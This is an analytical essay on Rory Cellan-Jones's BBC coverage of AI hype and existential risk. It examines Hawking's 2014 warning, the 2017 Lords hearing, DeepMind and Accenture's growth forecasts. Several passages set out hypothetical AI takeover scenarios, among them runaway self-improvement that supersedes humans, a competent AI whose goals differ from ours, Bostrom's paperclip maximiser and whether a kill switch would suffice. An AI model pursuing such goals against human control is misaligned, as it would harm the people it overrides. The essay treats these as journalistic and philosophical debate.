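# Rory Cellan-Jones's BBC reporting on AI hype and risk, 2014–2021

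## Who is Rory Cellan-Jones, and under what conditions did he report on AI?

Rory Cellan-Jones (born 1958) is a British journalist who worked at the BBC for 40 years and was its technology correspondent from January 2007 to October 2021. He covered the arrival of the smartphone, the growth of social networks and then the boom in artificial intelligence (AI), always for a general audience. In 2014 he interviewed the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could end the human race. In October 2017 he told a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, that he felt "partly responsible for the hype". Hype here means claims about what AI does, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence. The transcript of that session, *Rory Cellan-Jones, Sarah O'Connor and Andrew Orlowski* (House of Lords, 2017), is a good account of how he and his colleagues worked.

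### From business news to technology

Cellan-Jones did not train in AI. In an oral history interview, Archives of IT's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2021), he called his background in the sciences "shockingly poor". Physics was the only science exam he took at school, and it was his worst result. He studied modern languages at Cambridge and joined the BBC in 1981 as a researcher on a regional news programme in Leeds. In one of his earliest dealings with computers, he went on strike over the BBC's decision to install a system in its London television newsroom. The staff settled for £300 each. He became an on-screen reporter in Wales, returned to London in the late 1980s and began to specialise in business.

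Cellan-Jones became interested in technology through the stock market. In 1995 the BBC sent him to New York for a couple of weeks, where he watched the share price of Netscape, the early web browser company, rise sharply, and interviewed Bill Gates. The dotcom companies of the late 1990s interested him far more than reporting the annual results of Marks & Spencer "for the fourth time". His first book, *Dot.Bomb*, was about Britain's short dotcom boom, when firms with almost no revenue were briefly worth more than famous companies on the stock market. He had therefore seen a technology bubble inflate and burst before he reported on AI, but he had also seen that some of what came out of it was real, and he remembered the newsroom's astonishment on first trying Google. Both memories probably shaped how he later wrote about AI.

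The BBC made Cellan-Jones technology correspondent at the start of 2007. According to the Isle of Wight Literary Festival's *Rory Cellan-Jones*, his brief was to expand coverage of the internet's effects on business and society, and his first big story was Steve Jobs unveiling the iPhone. He reported for television and radio news and wrote articles for the BBC website and a blog, "dot rory". From 2014 he also presented *Tech Tent*, a weekly technology programme on the BBC World Service.

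Of these outlets, television carried the most weight inside the BBC, and a television report had to tell a whole story in a couple of hundred words. He told Archives of IT that for years colleagues regarded writing for the website as much less important, an attitude that had "only just gone away" by 2021. This matters when judging his AI coverage, because the main bulletins carried the short version of a story, while the qualifications often had to go elsewhere.

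Cellan-Jones's experience with SpinVox illustrates the problem, though one case can't establish a pattern. SpinVox, a British company, sold a service that turned voicemails into text, supposedly using AI. Cellan-Jones featured it a couple of times and later admitted that he had "swallowed the PR". After those reports, someone who worked there emailed him, met him in a café and showed him that people in call centres in Egypt and elsewhere were doing most of the transcription. He broke the story on *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme, and wrote about it at length online. The television bulletins, the BBC's most prized outlet, did not run it because it was "not big enough".

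As a reporter, Cellan-Jones dealt constantly with public relations. He recalled a figure of six PR people for every journalist and thought it probably still held. He also admitted a weakness for new gadgets. He said his biggest mistake was Google Glass, a headset that displayed information in front of the wearer's eye. He persuaded the BBC to get him one and wore it for three months before accepting that his friends and family were right and he looked like an idiot. His enthusiasm was embarrassing, but he used the product long enough to find out what was wrong with it. After leaving the BBC, he took advisory posts with the business services firm FTI Consulting and the communications agency Brands2Life, according to his agent Mary Greenham's page, *Rory Cellan-Jones*.

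### What changed in AI, and why it became a British story

AI had disappointed people before. In the 1980s, companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules written down by human specialists. The systems were expensive, needed constant updating and became less accurate as the number of rules grew. Interest and funding fell at the end of that decade, as they had in the 1970s. Researchers call these periods AI winters.

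Deep learning, the method behind the boom of the 2010s, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data instead of relying on hand-written rules. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Every connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To train a network to recognise cats, for example, engineers feed it a picture, compare its answer with the right one and have the computer adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a huge number of other pictures, without ever writing down what a cat looks like.

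The basic idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, but researchers lacked enough data, computing power and effective training techniques. From the mid-2000s, a team under Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher at the University of Toronto, showed that deep networks could beat the usual methods at tasks such as recognising images and speech. Cellan-Jones dated the end of the last AI winter to about 2012, when, he told the Lords, researchers "began to find ways of harnessing the huge stores of data" they had.

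Each of these systems did one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hawking called "full artificial intelligence", would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. It did not exist in the 2010s, and experts disagreed widely about when it might. Reporters were therefore covering both real technical advances in narrow systems and forecasts about general ones, and "AI" in a headline could refer to either.

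DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was trying to build AGI. Along the way it produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. This was ideal material for a BBC correspondent because it had a British laboratory, a dramatic public contest and a co-founder, Demis Hassabis, who could explain it. Cellan-Jones told the Lords that Hassabis was the best communicator "in this whole area".

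Journalists also faced some patriotic pressure. Andrew Orlowski, who gave evidence beside Cellan-Jones, told the committee that the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall had just left the room hoping the journalists would offer "a fantastic success story of Britain and AI". Hall was then co-chairing a government review of how to grow the British AI industry, and the review came out five days later.

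### The Lords hearing of 10 October 2017

This was the second evidence session of the committee's inquiry into AI. The committee heard three journalists together: Cellan-Jones; Sarah O'Connor, employment correspondent of the *Financial Times*; and Orlowski, executive editor of the technology news site *The Register*.

Cellan-Jones's main complaint about his own trade was that daily news depends on events. He said a reporter might tell the editor of the BBC's *Ten O'Clock News* that AI was going to have a huge impact on healthcare, and the editor would answer, "Yes, but what happened today?" His solution was to find a striking story that could illustrate the longer-term change, without hyping the technology or underestimating it. This approach is sensible, but it favours events such as a famous person's startling remark over gradual developments such as improvements in medical software.

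Cellan-Jones also received many promotional emails about AI. He read the peers some from that day, including a pitch for "AI wearable solutions for ageing population" and one about a Welsh AI firm's report on North Korean bioweapons. Five years earlier his inbox had been full of pitches about big data, and three years earlier they were about the cloud. O'Connor thought companies had relabelled their data analysis as AI because journalists were more likely to open the email.

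Cellan-Jones said AI was "possibly at the peak hype stage", referring to the hype cycle, which describes how a new technology passes from inflated expectations through disappointment to ordinary use. He credited the idea to Deloitte, but it comes from another consultancy, Gartner. The hype cycle is a loose generalisation, and nobody can use it to predict how deep the disappointment will go or how long it will last.

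Viscount Ridley, a peer and journalist, answered with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He suggested that the sceptical journalists might be right in ten years and the AI researchers, who had given evidence earlier that day, might be right in twenty. Cellan-Jones said this was "entirely possible". He said technology journalists recoil when a "tidal wave of hype" hits them but also like to excite their audiences, "so we are split on this". He reminded the peers that smartphones had spread much faster than many people predicted.

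Audience interest also encouraged coverage of AI. Cellan-Jones said AI was one of the few subjects that easily interested young people, whom the BBC was keen to reach. O'Connor said an article with robots or AI in the headline was "guaranteed" to get twice as many clicks. She gave no data and said there was no temptation to chase those readers at her own paper, but the committee quoted her remark in its report.

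Cellan-Jones had run a quick search of BBC stories the weekend before and found about one a day on AI, including one on Chinese peach farmers who had brought in experts to help them sort fruit and others on what automation might mean for women's jobs. He thought the BBC was doing "a pretty broad and, generally, sensible job, with the occasional bout of alarmism". His opinion deserves some weight as testimony, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the coverage because he worked for the BBC, as he half acknowledged ("I would say this"), and had done only a quick search.

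Orlowski was far harsher. He said journalists had been "very complicit in creating a kind of dream world or fantasy world", and that expectations of AI far exceeded anything that would arrive in five or ten years. He thought the most-quoted research on jobs had become circular, with the same few authors citing one another. He pointed out that Hinton had said a month earlier that the field might need to start again to achieve what people now expected of it. Hardly anyone outside the specialist press had noticed, Orlowski said. Cellan-Jones agreed "slightly", though "not in so extreme a way".

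At the end of the session, Lord St John of Bletso asked each witness for one recommendation. Orlowski wanted funders to back strange ideas for years without demanding quick returns, and O'Connor wanted the government to work out which jobs would stay and make sure they were decent. Cellan-Jones chose education and asked nothing of AI companies or the press. He wanted schools to be more flexible and to combine creativity with digital skills, as the games industry does when it employs artists and designers alongside mathematicians and physicists. He did not want every child to learn algorithms.

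### A yardstick from outside the newsroom

The three journalists were speaking from experience. A year later, the Oxford researchers Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. *An Industry-Led Debate* combined statistics with a closer reading of the coverage. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

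Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The institute's summary gives this figure as a third of articles, but Nielsen's later review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a third of the unique sources, which fits the original abstract better. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best answer to the problem. Brennen's team thought the coverage as a whole led readers to expect "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem", a sort of imitation AGI.

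The figures describe the British press at large, not Cellan-Jones's own reporting. They also don't show how sceptical the coverage was, because a story that starts from a product launch can still be sceptical, and a reporter may not believe the sources he quotes. But later research is consistent with the figures. Nielsen cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found coverage of AI to be largely positive and framed in economic terms.

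The Lords committee had been hearing nearly the opposite complaint from many AI researchers, who said that Hollywood and sensational reporting had given the public an unduly negative view of AI, and that talk of superintelligent machines drew attention away from more immediate problems. Other witnesses put part of the blame on researchers who exaggerated their claims to win grants. In its report, dated 16 April 2018, the committee took a position close to Cellan-Jones's own, that coverage was extensive and important, and occasionally sensationalist. It said that the government should not intervene in how the media reported AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it, but should build public confidence in using AI and explain the risks.

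A reporter in those years could go wrong by frightening people about distant dangers or by repeating companies' claims about their products. The researchers who complained to the Lords were objecting to the first fault. The second was more common, according to the Reuters Institute's figures.

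## How did he report the warnings that AI could end humanity?

Of all Cellan-Jones's work on AI, the Hawking interview is the most open to the charge of frightening people. Hawking had already given the same warning in May 2014, when he put his name to an article in *The Independent*, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The article started from a Hollywood film about a rogue AI and argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". According to TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, his co-authors were Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Tegmark and Wilczek are physicists, but Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Seven months later, the BBC took the same warning, from Hawking alone, to a much larger audience.

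### The article of 2 December 2014

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. Intel had just built him a new system, and SwiftKey, a British firm that made a smartphone keyboard, had helped with software that learned his habits and suggested his next word. Cellan-Jones asked him about AI because of that software, and Hawking answered with a warning that AI could end humanity. Cellan-Jones explained why he had asked in a BBC follow-up the same week, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*

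The BBC news story *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* opens with Hawking's warning that developing full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". A couple of lines later it notes that others are "less gloomy". It then describes Hawking's speech software, gives his reasoning in two short quotations and turns to Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who gets about as much space as Hawking's argument. Next it covers fears about jobs and Elon Musk's remark that AI is "our biggest existential threat". The rest is about the internet and Hawking's robotic voice, which he refused to change because it had become his trademark.

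The article is fairly careful for a daily news story. It includes a second opinion, puts no date on the danger, and keeps Hawking's "could". It does leave out one small hedge, the "But I think" that Hawking said before the famous sentence in the broadcast, as Rappler quoted it.

Other outlets were less restrained. The Register jokingly ran the story under "RISE of the MACHINES" (*Hawking*, 2014), and Rappler compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films. Ingham and Mollard's *Artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that a "dark, dystopian view" of AI had returned to the headlines. The BBC also put a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2* at the top of Cellan-Jones's follow-up.

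He gave the subject a *Tech Tent* special three days after the interview. The programme notes for the BBC's *Tech Tent 47* (2014) list Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University in California, SwiftKey's Ben Medlock and the musician and technology investor will.i.am as the people responding to Hawking. Medlock knew a lot about machine learning, but his company's product was also part of the story. The notes don't list Russell, an AI researcher who shared Hawking's concern and could have explained it.

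### Hawking's argument, and whether Carpenter answered it

The argument in the BBC story has three steps:

1. People develop "full artificial intelligence" (AGI), which matches or surpasses them.
2. It takes off on its own and redesigns itself at an ever increasing rate.
3. Humans, held back by slow biological evolution, can't compete and are "superseded".

Each step depends on further assumptions. The first assumes that AGI is possible. The second assumes that the AI is good at designing AI, and that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If every gain took ten times as much work as the last, a machine could keep improving itself forever without taking off. The second step also assumes that shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments wouldn't slow the process much.

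The third step is the weakest as stated, because people don't mainly compete by evolving. They can fly without having evolved to, and their tools and institutions change in years. They could also use AI to monitor other AI, so Hawking needs the further claim that all of this would be too slow as well. Being superseded also doesn't mean dying. Computers overtook the best human chess players long ago without harming them. To show that a superior machine would end humanity, Hawking would have to explain what it would be trying to do and why nobody could stop it.

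Hawking later filled that last gap in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published after his death in 2018. He wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A system that is extremely good at achieving its goals is dangerous if those goals differ from ours. He compared it to someone running a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. This argument is much better than the one the BBC's audience got, and it doesn't need killer robots. It was also available in 2014. The writer Chace (2016) thought Hawking's comments owed a lot to Russell and to *Superintelligence*, the book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

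Carpenter's reply barely addressed this argument. He thought AGI was a long way off in computing power and algorithms but would arrive "in the next few decades", and he believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Once a machine exceeded human intelligence, he said, nobody could know whether it would help us, sideline us or "conceivably" destroy us, but he was betting on a good outcome. So he accepted the first step and, though more optimistic, gave no reason to reject the other two. To rebut the argument, he would have had to explain why self-improvement would be slow or how people would keep control. Readers of the article learned that experts disagreed, but very little about what they disagreed on.

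A later Hawking statement, which Factor's *Stephen Hawking* reported, repeats Carpenter's list of outcomes almost verbatim: helped, "ignored by it and sidelined", or "conceivably destroyed". It also warns that clever machines will "swiftly destroy millions of jobs", which the 2014 BBC story gave as background, not as a quotation from Hawking. The book chapter similarly turns the BBC's paraphrase of Hawking's fears into the first person. Hawking, or someone who helped him draft, seems to have worked from the article. Carpenter's words were supposedly a rebuttal, but Hawking could adopt them without changing his position, which suggests they rebutted little of it.

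Medlock did better in the follow-up, where he gave a reason for his view. He pointed out that AI's founders, including Alan Turing, had greatly overestimated how fast it would progress. He thought replicating the human mind was a distant prospect and advised taking any talk of imminent AGI "with a big pinch of salt". His argument is about timing, so it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Medlock also said that anyone working in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention.

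### What the critics objected to

The fullest attack on the argument itself came from Mark Bishop, an AI researcher and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* he gave three reasons why computers will never reproduce the whole human mind:

- They lack understanding. Here Bishop relied on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories correctly without understanding them.
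- They lack consciousness. If running a program were enough to make a robot conscious, Bishop argued, then consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea.
- They lack mathematical insight, which the physicist Roger Penrose thinks no algorithm can capture.

Even if Bishop is right about the first two, Hawking's argument survives, because it needs a machine that can design better machines, not one that understands or feels anything. Searle's program, for example, gives the right answers without understanding them. Penrose's claim is more relevant because it limits what computers can do, but a system could fall short of the best mathematicians' insight and still be better than people at designing chips and training software. Bishop's warning about autonomous weapons is stronger than these objections, and it suggests that AI might threaten humanity without ever becoming cleverer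 than us. He feared such weapons precisely because they are stupid, and thought that badly designed ones, set against each other, could escalate a dangerous situation into a catastrophe.

Others questioned Hawking's expertise. Mind Matters (2018), a website sceptical of strong claims for AI, complained that famous people who worry about AI, such as Hawking, Musk and Henry Kissinger, don't write as though they understand the state of the technology. That is a reason to look for a better-qualified source, and the May article had one in Russell. David Dowe, however, took the warning seriously in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?* (2014) and welcomed the discussion.

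Chace thought Hawking's remarks were important, but he complained that the papers were full of pictures of the Terminator for a year or so afterwards, a period he called "the Great Robot Freak-Out of 2015". He thought the coverage scared readers and also made sensible researchers cringe, so that some of them played down the real risks or stopped talking about them. He gave no figures, but his explanation is plausible. If he's right, lurid coverage makes it harder for the public to hear sober warnings from the people best placed to give them.

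### "Prophets of AI doom"

Cellan-Jones's tone began to change within days of the interview. He ended his follow-up by calling human obsolescence "a distant nightmare", but wrote that questions about how much freedom to give intelligent gadgets were "with us right now". He repeatedly made that contrast afterwards.

In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In his BBC report, *Stephen Hawking - will AI kill or save humankind?*, Cellan-Jones grouped him with Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak as "prophets of AI doom" and credited them with wanting to get the world thinking. The report was fair to the speech. A comparison with the transcript, Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, shows that it kept Hawking's hopes of ending disease and poverty and his warning that nobody yet knew whether powerful AI would prove a blessing or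 a disaster. It left out what was arguably his most practical point, a worry about "new ways for the few to oppress the many".

Cellan-Jones's jokes are less fair, because they leave out the argument about self-improvement. He summed up the 2014 warning as a vision in which "robots decide they don't need us any more", and the centre's task as finding out "whether AI is going to kill us or not".

He contrasted Hawking with Margaret Boden, who had worked on AI for more than 50 years. She told him she had long seen the need for such a debate, but she wasn't worried about imminent extinction and doubted that AI was advancing at breakneck speed. She was worried about Japan's enthusiasm for robots in the care of old and sick people, because it might be dehumanising. "I'm scared of that," she said. Boden was an excellent choice, far better qualified than Carpenter, and her concern was specific.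 But nothing Cellan-Jones had quoted from Hawking called extinction imminent. Her reply shows which problem she would work on first, but not whether Hawking was wrong about the later one. Cellan-Jones nevertheless treated the matter as more or less settled, ending the article by describing care robots as "rather more urgent than the threat from some future Terminator".

### "Partly responsible for the hype"

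A year later, Cellan-Jones told the House of Lords committee that he felt partly responsible for the hype because of his interview with Hawking. As he remembered it, Hawking had called AI "likely to kill us all" within 40 or 50 years.

The 2014 story gives no timescale from Hawking, and neither do the accounts of the broadcast in The Register and Rappler. The BBC also released a video of the whole conversation, *Stephen Hawking: Full interview with Rory Cellan-Jones*, so Hawking may have named a date in a passage that nobody quoted. Or Cellan-Jones may have blended several remarks. Carpenter had spoken of the next few decades, and "50 years from now" appears in the follow-up, in a sentence about whether Google's owners might one day drop their promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

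The bigger change is that Cellan-Jones turned "could" into "likely". Hawking's published statement was that AGI could end the human race. Even in his later chapter, he gave a date for computers overtaking people in intelligence, "at some point in the next hundred years", but didn't say that this would probably kill everyone. Cellan-Jones was speaking off the cuff, and no doubt partly for laughs, but he gave the peers a much cruder prediction than the one he had reported.

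Whether "hype" is the right word also depends on the claim. The claim that everyone will probably be dead by about 2060 goes well beyond any evidence available in 2014. The claim that AI could end humanity, with no date given, is different, and calling it hype assumes that the argument behind it is bad. Cellan-Jones gave no reason to think so. He said that people probably needn't worry about such things in the near term, and should worry instead about bias in algorithms and the infrastructure for driverless cars.

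### Floridi's lottery

In December 2017 he did air a reason to dismiss the warnings. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, appeared on the year's last *Tech Tent*, and Cellan-Jones (2017) summarised his view in *Tech Tent considers all sides of the AI debate*. Floridi argued that we should separate what is possible from what is plausible. Winning the lottery every time you buy a ticket is possible but not plausible, and he put the danger of AI wiping us out in the same class. He called it "a distraction" that didn't deserve our time.

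The distinction is a good one. Showing that a danger is logically possible isn't enough to justify spending money or airtime on it, and the few sentences from Hawking that the BBC had broadcast in 2014 did little more than that. Anyone who wants the public to worry should also give a reason to think the danger might really happen.

The lottery is a bad comparison, though. We can calculate the odds of winning a lottery because we know how it works. A single ticket's chance of winning the main British jackpot at the time was about one in 45 million, and the chance of winning twice running was about one in two thousand trillion. Nobody can calculate the odds for AGI, because nobody knows how hard it is to build or control. Floridi's example also involves winning every time, whereas a catastrophe has to happen only once. Ignoring the danger would be sensible if it were as improbable as repeated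 jackpots, but the analogy assumes that improbability, which is the point in dispute.

Calling the threat a distraction is a separate claim about what deserves attention. On the programme, the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox agreed with Floridi that other matters were more pressing, citing low public trust in technology firms, hidden bias and bots that spread nonsense. An editor has to choose between topics because a half-hour programme can't cover everything. The trade-off is less obvious for society as a whole, which can pay some people to study bias and others to study loss of control.

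The Lords committee reached a view close to Floridi's. Its *AI in the UK* (2018) concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines. The next day, the Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) objected to the omission of superintelligence and cited Hawking.

### Did the researchers who took the risk seriously get a hearing?

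Bostrom, the best-known academic advocate of the extinction warning, spoke to the same committee just before Cellan-Jones and didn't mention extinction. The chairman had asked about the coming decade, so Bostrom talked about better search and advertising, self-driving cars, surveillance, face recognition and autonomous weapons. He said current systems were strong at recognising patterns but had a "very limited ability to use reasoning and common sense". He warned against assuming that a robot that can do one human task can do all the others. He also didn't think AI would clearly be the main cause of job losses within ten years.

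He came nearest to his usual subject when he referred to "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He suggested that it might not be too early to commit to AI that benefits all of humanity, but said that this had no bearing on present systems or next year's laws. A journalist could have used his remarks to show that worrying about the long term is compatible with being sober about the short term. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist on the same panel, said that general AI was "not in sight".

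Cellan-Jones told the peers that the three scientists were "pretty good communicators" whom the BBC tried "to put on air a lot". Yet his article about the day, *Artificial intelligence - hype, hope and fear*, mentions "three leading scientists, including Prof Hall" and names neither Bostrom nor Wooldridge. The omission had an innocent reason, since Hall's government review had just come out and most of the article is about that. But readers couldn't learn from the article that Bostrom had been there, or how moderate he had sounded.

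The BBC as a whole did give the case some airtime. Stephen Sackur interviewed Bostrom for half an hour on *HARDtalk* (*Nick Bostrom, Director of The Future of Humanity Institute*). Bostrom and the writer James Barrat also discussed on BBC radio whether a simple kill switch would be enough to make a superintelligent AI safe, according to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Inquiry*, another BBC programme, asked its expert witnesses how people might avoid "being turned into paperclips", as Calo put it in *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* The phrase refers to Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything else to make them.

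Cellan-Jones's own two articles from December 2014 don't quote Bostrom or Russell, and neither do his articles from October 2016 and December 2017. Musk gets a line, but the case for the risk comes almost entirely from Hawking, a physicist. The doubts come from people who worked on AI or its ethics, such as Medlock, Boden and Floridi. A reader could easily have concluded that celebrities were worried while experts were relaxed. Plenty of experts were relaxed, including an unnamed Oxford colleague of Bostrom's quoted in the Financial Times, who wouldn't have put runaway superintelligence among the top ten existential threats and called it "a second half of the 21st century problem". But Russell was an expert too, and he was worried from the start.

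### Since then

Cellan-Jones's 2021 book *Always On* is mainly about smartphones and social media. A review on the technology blog shkspr.mobi praised him for admitting which of his predictions had been wrong and for skewering "hype-chasers". The book portrays Musk as a man whose promise to change the world turns into "hollow words". It is criticising Musk's promises here, which doesn't settle whether his warnings about AI were right.

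The warning returned in May 2023, this time from different people. Hundreds of experts signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton was at the top of the list and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had also signed. The BBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn", was nearly the same as the 2014 headline. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, was surprised by the coverage. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't expect extinction and had understood the statement to mean that the risk was worth taking seriously without panicking. The list of names therefore somewhat overstates how many signatories feared extinction. But nobody could dismiss Hinton as a physicist straying outside his field, since he had done as much as anyone to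 make deep learning work.

By March 2026 the public conversation had "moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That doesn't tell us how worried people were. Hinton still took the risk seriously. Wright (2026), who first interviewed him in 1983, describes him as holding out some hope for humanity, but only if people appreciate "the very real prospect of catastrophe, even extinction". Wright also gives a reason for concern that Hawking didn't mention in his answer to the BBC. It is very hard to understand what happens inside a large neural network, and therefore hard to predict what it will do.

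## How did he test what DeepMind, the industry and government said AI would do?

Cellan-Jones usually tested claims about what AI does now, or what it will do for the economy, by comparing them with what he could see around him or by putting a sceptic on air. These claims were easier to test than the warning that AI would one day end humanity, which nobody in 2014 could check, and he heard far more of them. His approach worked well against forecasts of a sudden economic transformation, but it was a poorer guide to how far the research might go.

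### DeepMind: games, hospitals and moving goalposts

AlphaGo's win in March 2016 was a real advance. Go has too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could concentrate on the strongest lines of play. DeepMind trained it on records of human games and then on games it played against itself.

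The BBC covered the match on programmes ranging from *Today* to a radio comedy show. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* lists the BBC's items but not its reporters, so it doesn't show what Cellan-Jones thought of the match at the time. The following year, in his October 2017 article *Artificial intelligence - hype, hope and fear*, he counted the victory among AI's "great recent triumphs" and called the documentary *AlphaGo* "excellent and surprisingly touching".

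Cellan-Jones praised Hassabis at the Lords hearing, but Orlowski was less impressed, according to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Orlowski agreed that Hassabis was "a phenomenal showman" but reminded the peers that "these are games". He argued that big gains in productivity would require a robot that could make sense of the "dirty data of the world". He had already cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make a computer play adult games well than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

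Orlowski had a point, because a Go program has complete information, fixed rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as its owners can pay for, and a hospital offers none of these. Hassabis seemed aware of the difference. In the BBC's *Google achieves AI 'breakthrough' by beating Go champion*, published before the match with Lee, he said DeepMind was moving on to 3D games and simulations "much more like the real world". But Orlowski was wrong to call playing games "fantastically easy", because programmers had struggled with Go for decades. DeepMind later used deep learning to predict the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. It used a different system, so this doesn't prove that skill at Go transfers to anything else. Still, Cellan-Jones was right not to dismiss DeepMind as a games company.

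In 2017 there was little evidence of what AI could do in hospitals. DeepMind's app for NHS staff, Streams, didn't use AI. In a post on DeepMind's site titled *Why doesn't Streams use AI?*, King (2017) called the question fair and one of those he heard most often. Eileen Burbidge, an investor who sat on the independent review panel for DeepMind's health work, told the Lords committee that the company was finding NHS data far harder to prepare than data in other countries.

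A month after King's post, Cellan-Jones wrote that in health there had been "a lot of talk and little action so far". He was right, but he didn't mention a strong example. Streams, a hospital app made by DeepMind, Britain's most famous AI laboratory, used no AI. The article also discussed public trust in technology, but left out that summer's ruling by the data protection regulator that the Royal Free hospital in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test the app.

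He did defend the field against its critics there. "We keep moving the goalposts," he wrote. Thirty years earlier, he argued, people would have thought instant translation a miracle, and now they complained that Google's translating earphones sometimes got things wrong, or asked why AlphaGo couldn't do the washing up. I think the first complaint is a bit ungrateful, since imperfect translation is still translation, but the second is fairer than he allowed. DeepMind was trying to build AGI, so it's reasonable to ask how much closer a program that plays one game had brought it.

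An academic had tweeted to Cellan-Jones that the goalposts were moving the other way, and he quoted the tweet in full. The academic wrote that the quickest progress in AI had come from "downgrading what is considered AI" until any old algorithm counted. Both complaints can be true, since the public soon gets used to a new feat and companies can relabel old software.

### The claims in the Hall–Pesenti review

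The October 2017 article is the best example of Cellan-Jones checking a forecast line by line. It opens with the press releases he had shown the Lords, one of which promised that AI would power "a significant part of the insurance industry" within a decade. That promise is hard to prove wrong because nobody has said what "significant" means.

He mainly criticised the government review led by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti. They wanted more academic research, more training, more open datasets and more companies using AI. Cellan-Jones called these ideas "eminently sensible and uncontroversial". But he objected to the belief behind them, that AI was about to transform the economy and that this made the matter urgent. He wrote that its effect so far on jobs, healthcare and transport "appears minimal".

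He introduced Hall and Pesenti as "two distinguished computer scientists". The UK government (2017) also identified Pesenti as chief executive of BenevolentTech, an AI company, when it announced the review. Readers should have been told that one of the review's two leaders stood to gain if ministers and investors believed it, though that doesn't make the review wrong.

Cellan-Jones then took three of the review's claims in turn. The first was that Britain was about to enter an era in which much of its prosperity would come from "the systems and machines we create". He answered that this had always been true, from the wheel to the spinning jenny to the dishwasher. It's a good answer because it shows how little the claim commits anyone to. He asked whether AI would raise living standards as much as mass production had in the 1950s and 1960s.

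The second claim was that technology would develop even faster, with AI driving much of the acceleration. He said this was perhaps "little more than a leap of faith" and pointed to how slowly the physical world was changing.

For the third claim, Hall and Pesenti cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add $814bn (£630bn) to the British economy by 2035, raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%. The measure was gross value added, which is close to GDP. An economist Cellan-Jones knew found the growth figure "staggering", and Cellan-Jones added that it would beat the boom decades of the 1950s and 1960s. He was right about the 1960s, when growth averaged about 3.4% a year, based on figures in the OECD's *National Accounts* (2026).

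### Doing Accenture's sum

Hall and Pesenti's wording of the estimate is ambiguous. The £630bn could be a total built up over many years or the gain in one year, and the 3.9% could be an average or a final rate. In the Accenture study itself, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, the £630bn is extra output in the single year 2035, and 3.9% is the growth rate in that year, once the economy has absorbed AI. The looser "by 2035" appears in Accenture's press release on Business Wire, *Artificial Intelligence Poised Double Annual Economic Growth*, and Hall and Pesenti repeated it almost word for word in their review. Cellan-Jones called 3.9% a "trend" rate, which is fair because Accenture presented it as a lasting new state of the economy.

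The two numbers are hard to reconcile, though. Accenture put British output in 2035 at $3,206bn without AI and $4,020bn with it, a difference of about 25%. If AI's boost to growth climbed steadily from nothing in 2016 to 1.4 percentage points in 2035, the economy would end up only about 14% bigger. To reach 25%, growth would have to average about 1.2 points above the baseline for all 19 years. So either most of the boost had to arrive almost at once, or it had to exceed 1.4 points in the middle years. Both are odd in a study that chose 2035 because new technology takes time to have an effect.

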